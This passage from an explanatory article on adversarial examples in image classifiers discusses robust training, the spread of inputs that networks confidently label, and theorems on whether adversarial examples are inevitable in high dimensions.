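The leading CIFAR-10 network used 300 million synthetic training pictures. Two networks of the same smaller design reached 64.20% with one million synthetic pictures and 70.69% with 50 million, although their training methods also differed. Extra pictures can help here because adversarial training moves pictures off the manifold before the network learns from them, and each new picture gives the attack another starting point.

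Robust networks still tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 leaderboard entries with ordinary networks. Where an entry had an ordinary counterpart of the same design, the robust version was on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments with letters, 1.5 to 2 times as much training data closed this gap. Their task was far simpler, but they argue that models can in general be both robust and accurate. The 98 CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's comparison date from 2018 to 2024, so they do not reflect any progress since then.

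### Static that a network confidently calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, not just those near photographs. They started from random static and used gradient steps to alter it until the network gave a class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. After collecting many such pictures, they measured how widely the pictures were spread:

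participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the pictures along one of their principal directions. If three directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, which uses the distances between neighbouring pictures, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The pictures that the network confidently labelled still looked like static.

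The pattern also held for larger pictures. An ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's ratio exceeded 135,000 both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a meaningless string of letters.

Salvatore's team argues that this spread causes adversarial examples, because a photograph of a dog cannot be far from a "cat" set that extends in nearly every direction. They illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to its average squared distance from a random picture. The squared distance is therefore about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions, and falls to about 50 for one with all 3,072. That is still a distance of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.7, so the illustration accounts for the trend but not for the success of such small changes.

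They tested the prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had lower ratios, and random static was further from their sets of confident inputs. The most robust had ratios of about 250, still far above the ratio of 10 for photographs. When the team altered static to suit a network, it sometimes turned into a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but only for the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest ratios. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% produced no recognisable pictures.

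The ratios measure spread, not dimension in the strict sense. A network's confidence changes continuously, so a picture to which it gives 95% has neighbours above 90% in all 3,072 directions. Every network's set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even when its ratio is 250. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people would still recognise a cat after a slight change to any pixel, but a dataset does not include all those variations. People and networks do differ, though, because people would not call static a cat.

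The ratio and robustness are correlated across the 18 networks, but adversarial training could lower the ratio and raise robustness without one causing the other. Training networks to have a smaller spread and checking whether they become more robust would be a more direct test.

### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Some theorists have argued that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples in high dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues proved that even a perfect classifier would have them near almost every input if the pictures in each class were spread fairly evenly through the space of possible pictures.

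Real pictures do not seem to satisfy that condition. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) enclosed the pictures of each class in a box and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. They used photos of vegetable seeds and food, as well as AI-generated images. The theorem guarantees something only if π times the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ. The smallest λ they report for a class is 0.66. Typical attacks have a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less, which is too small by a factor of more than 2,000.

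The team made dozens of edited copies of each original to have enough pictures for this calculation, so the true classes may be more varied than the boxes suggest. But the shortfall is so large that the theorem probably does not apply. This does not prove that a robust classifier exists, because the classes would also have to be far enough apart.

The team then trained 192 networks on the same kinds of pictures at four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Attacks on larger pictures needed smaller changes per pixel, even when the networks had defences. For a seed classifier built on CLIP, the typical change per pixel needed for an attack to succeed 90% of the time fell from 0.34 brightness levels to 0.11, but the total length of the change roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29, because it covered many more pixels. Larger pictures are more vulnerable by the per-pixel measure, which is closer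 to what people notice, but less vulnerable by total length.

Some of the vulnerability may come from the networks themselves. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that untrained networks with random weights usually have adversarial examples. Training on data that lie on a thin manifold might preserve some of this random behaviour, as in the linear example with the unused inputs. But the proof doesn't cover trained networks, and its guarantee is strong only when each position in the input has many channels, whereas a pixel in a colour photograph has three. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether attacks get easier on larger pictures because of the data and their geometry or because of how the networks are built.
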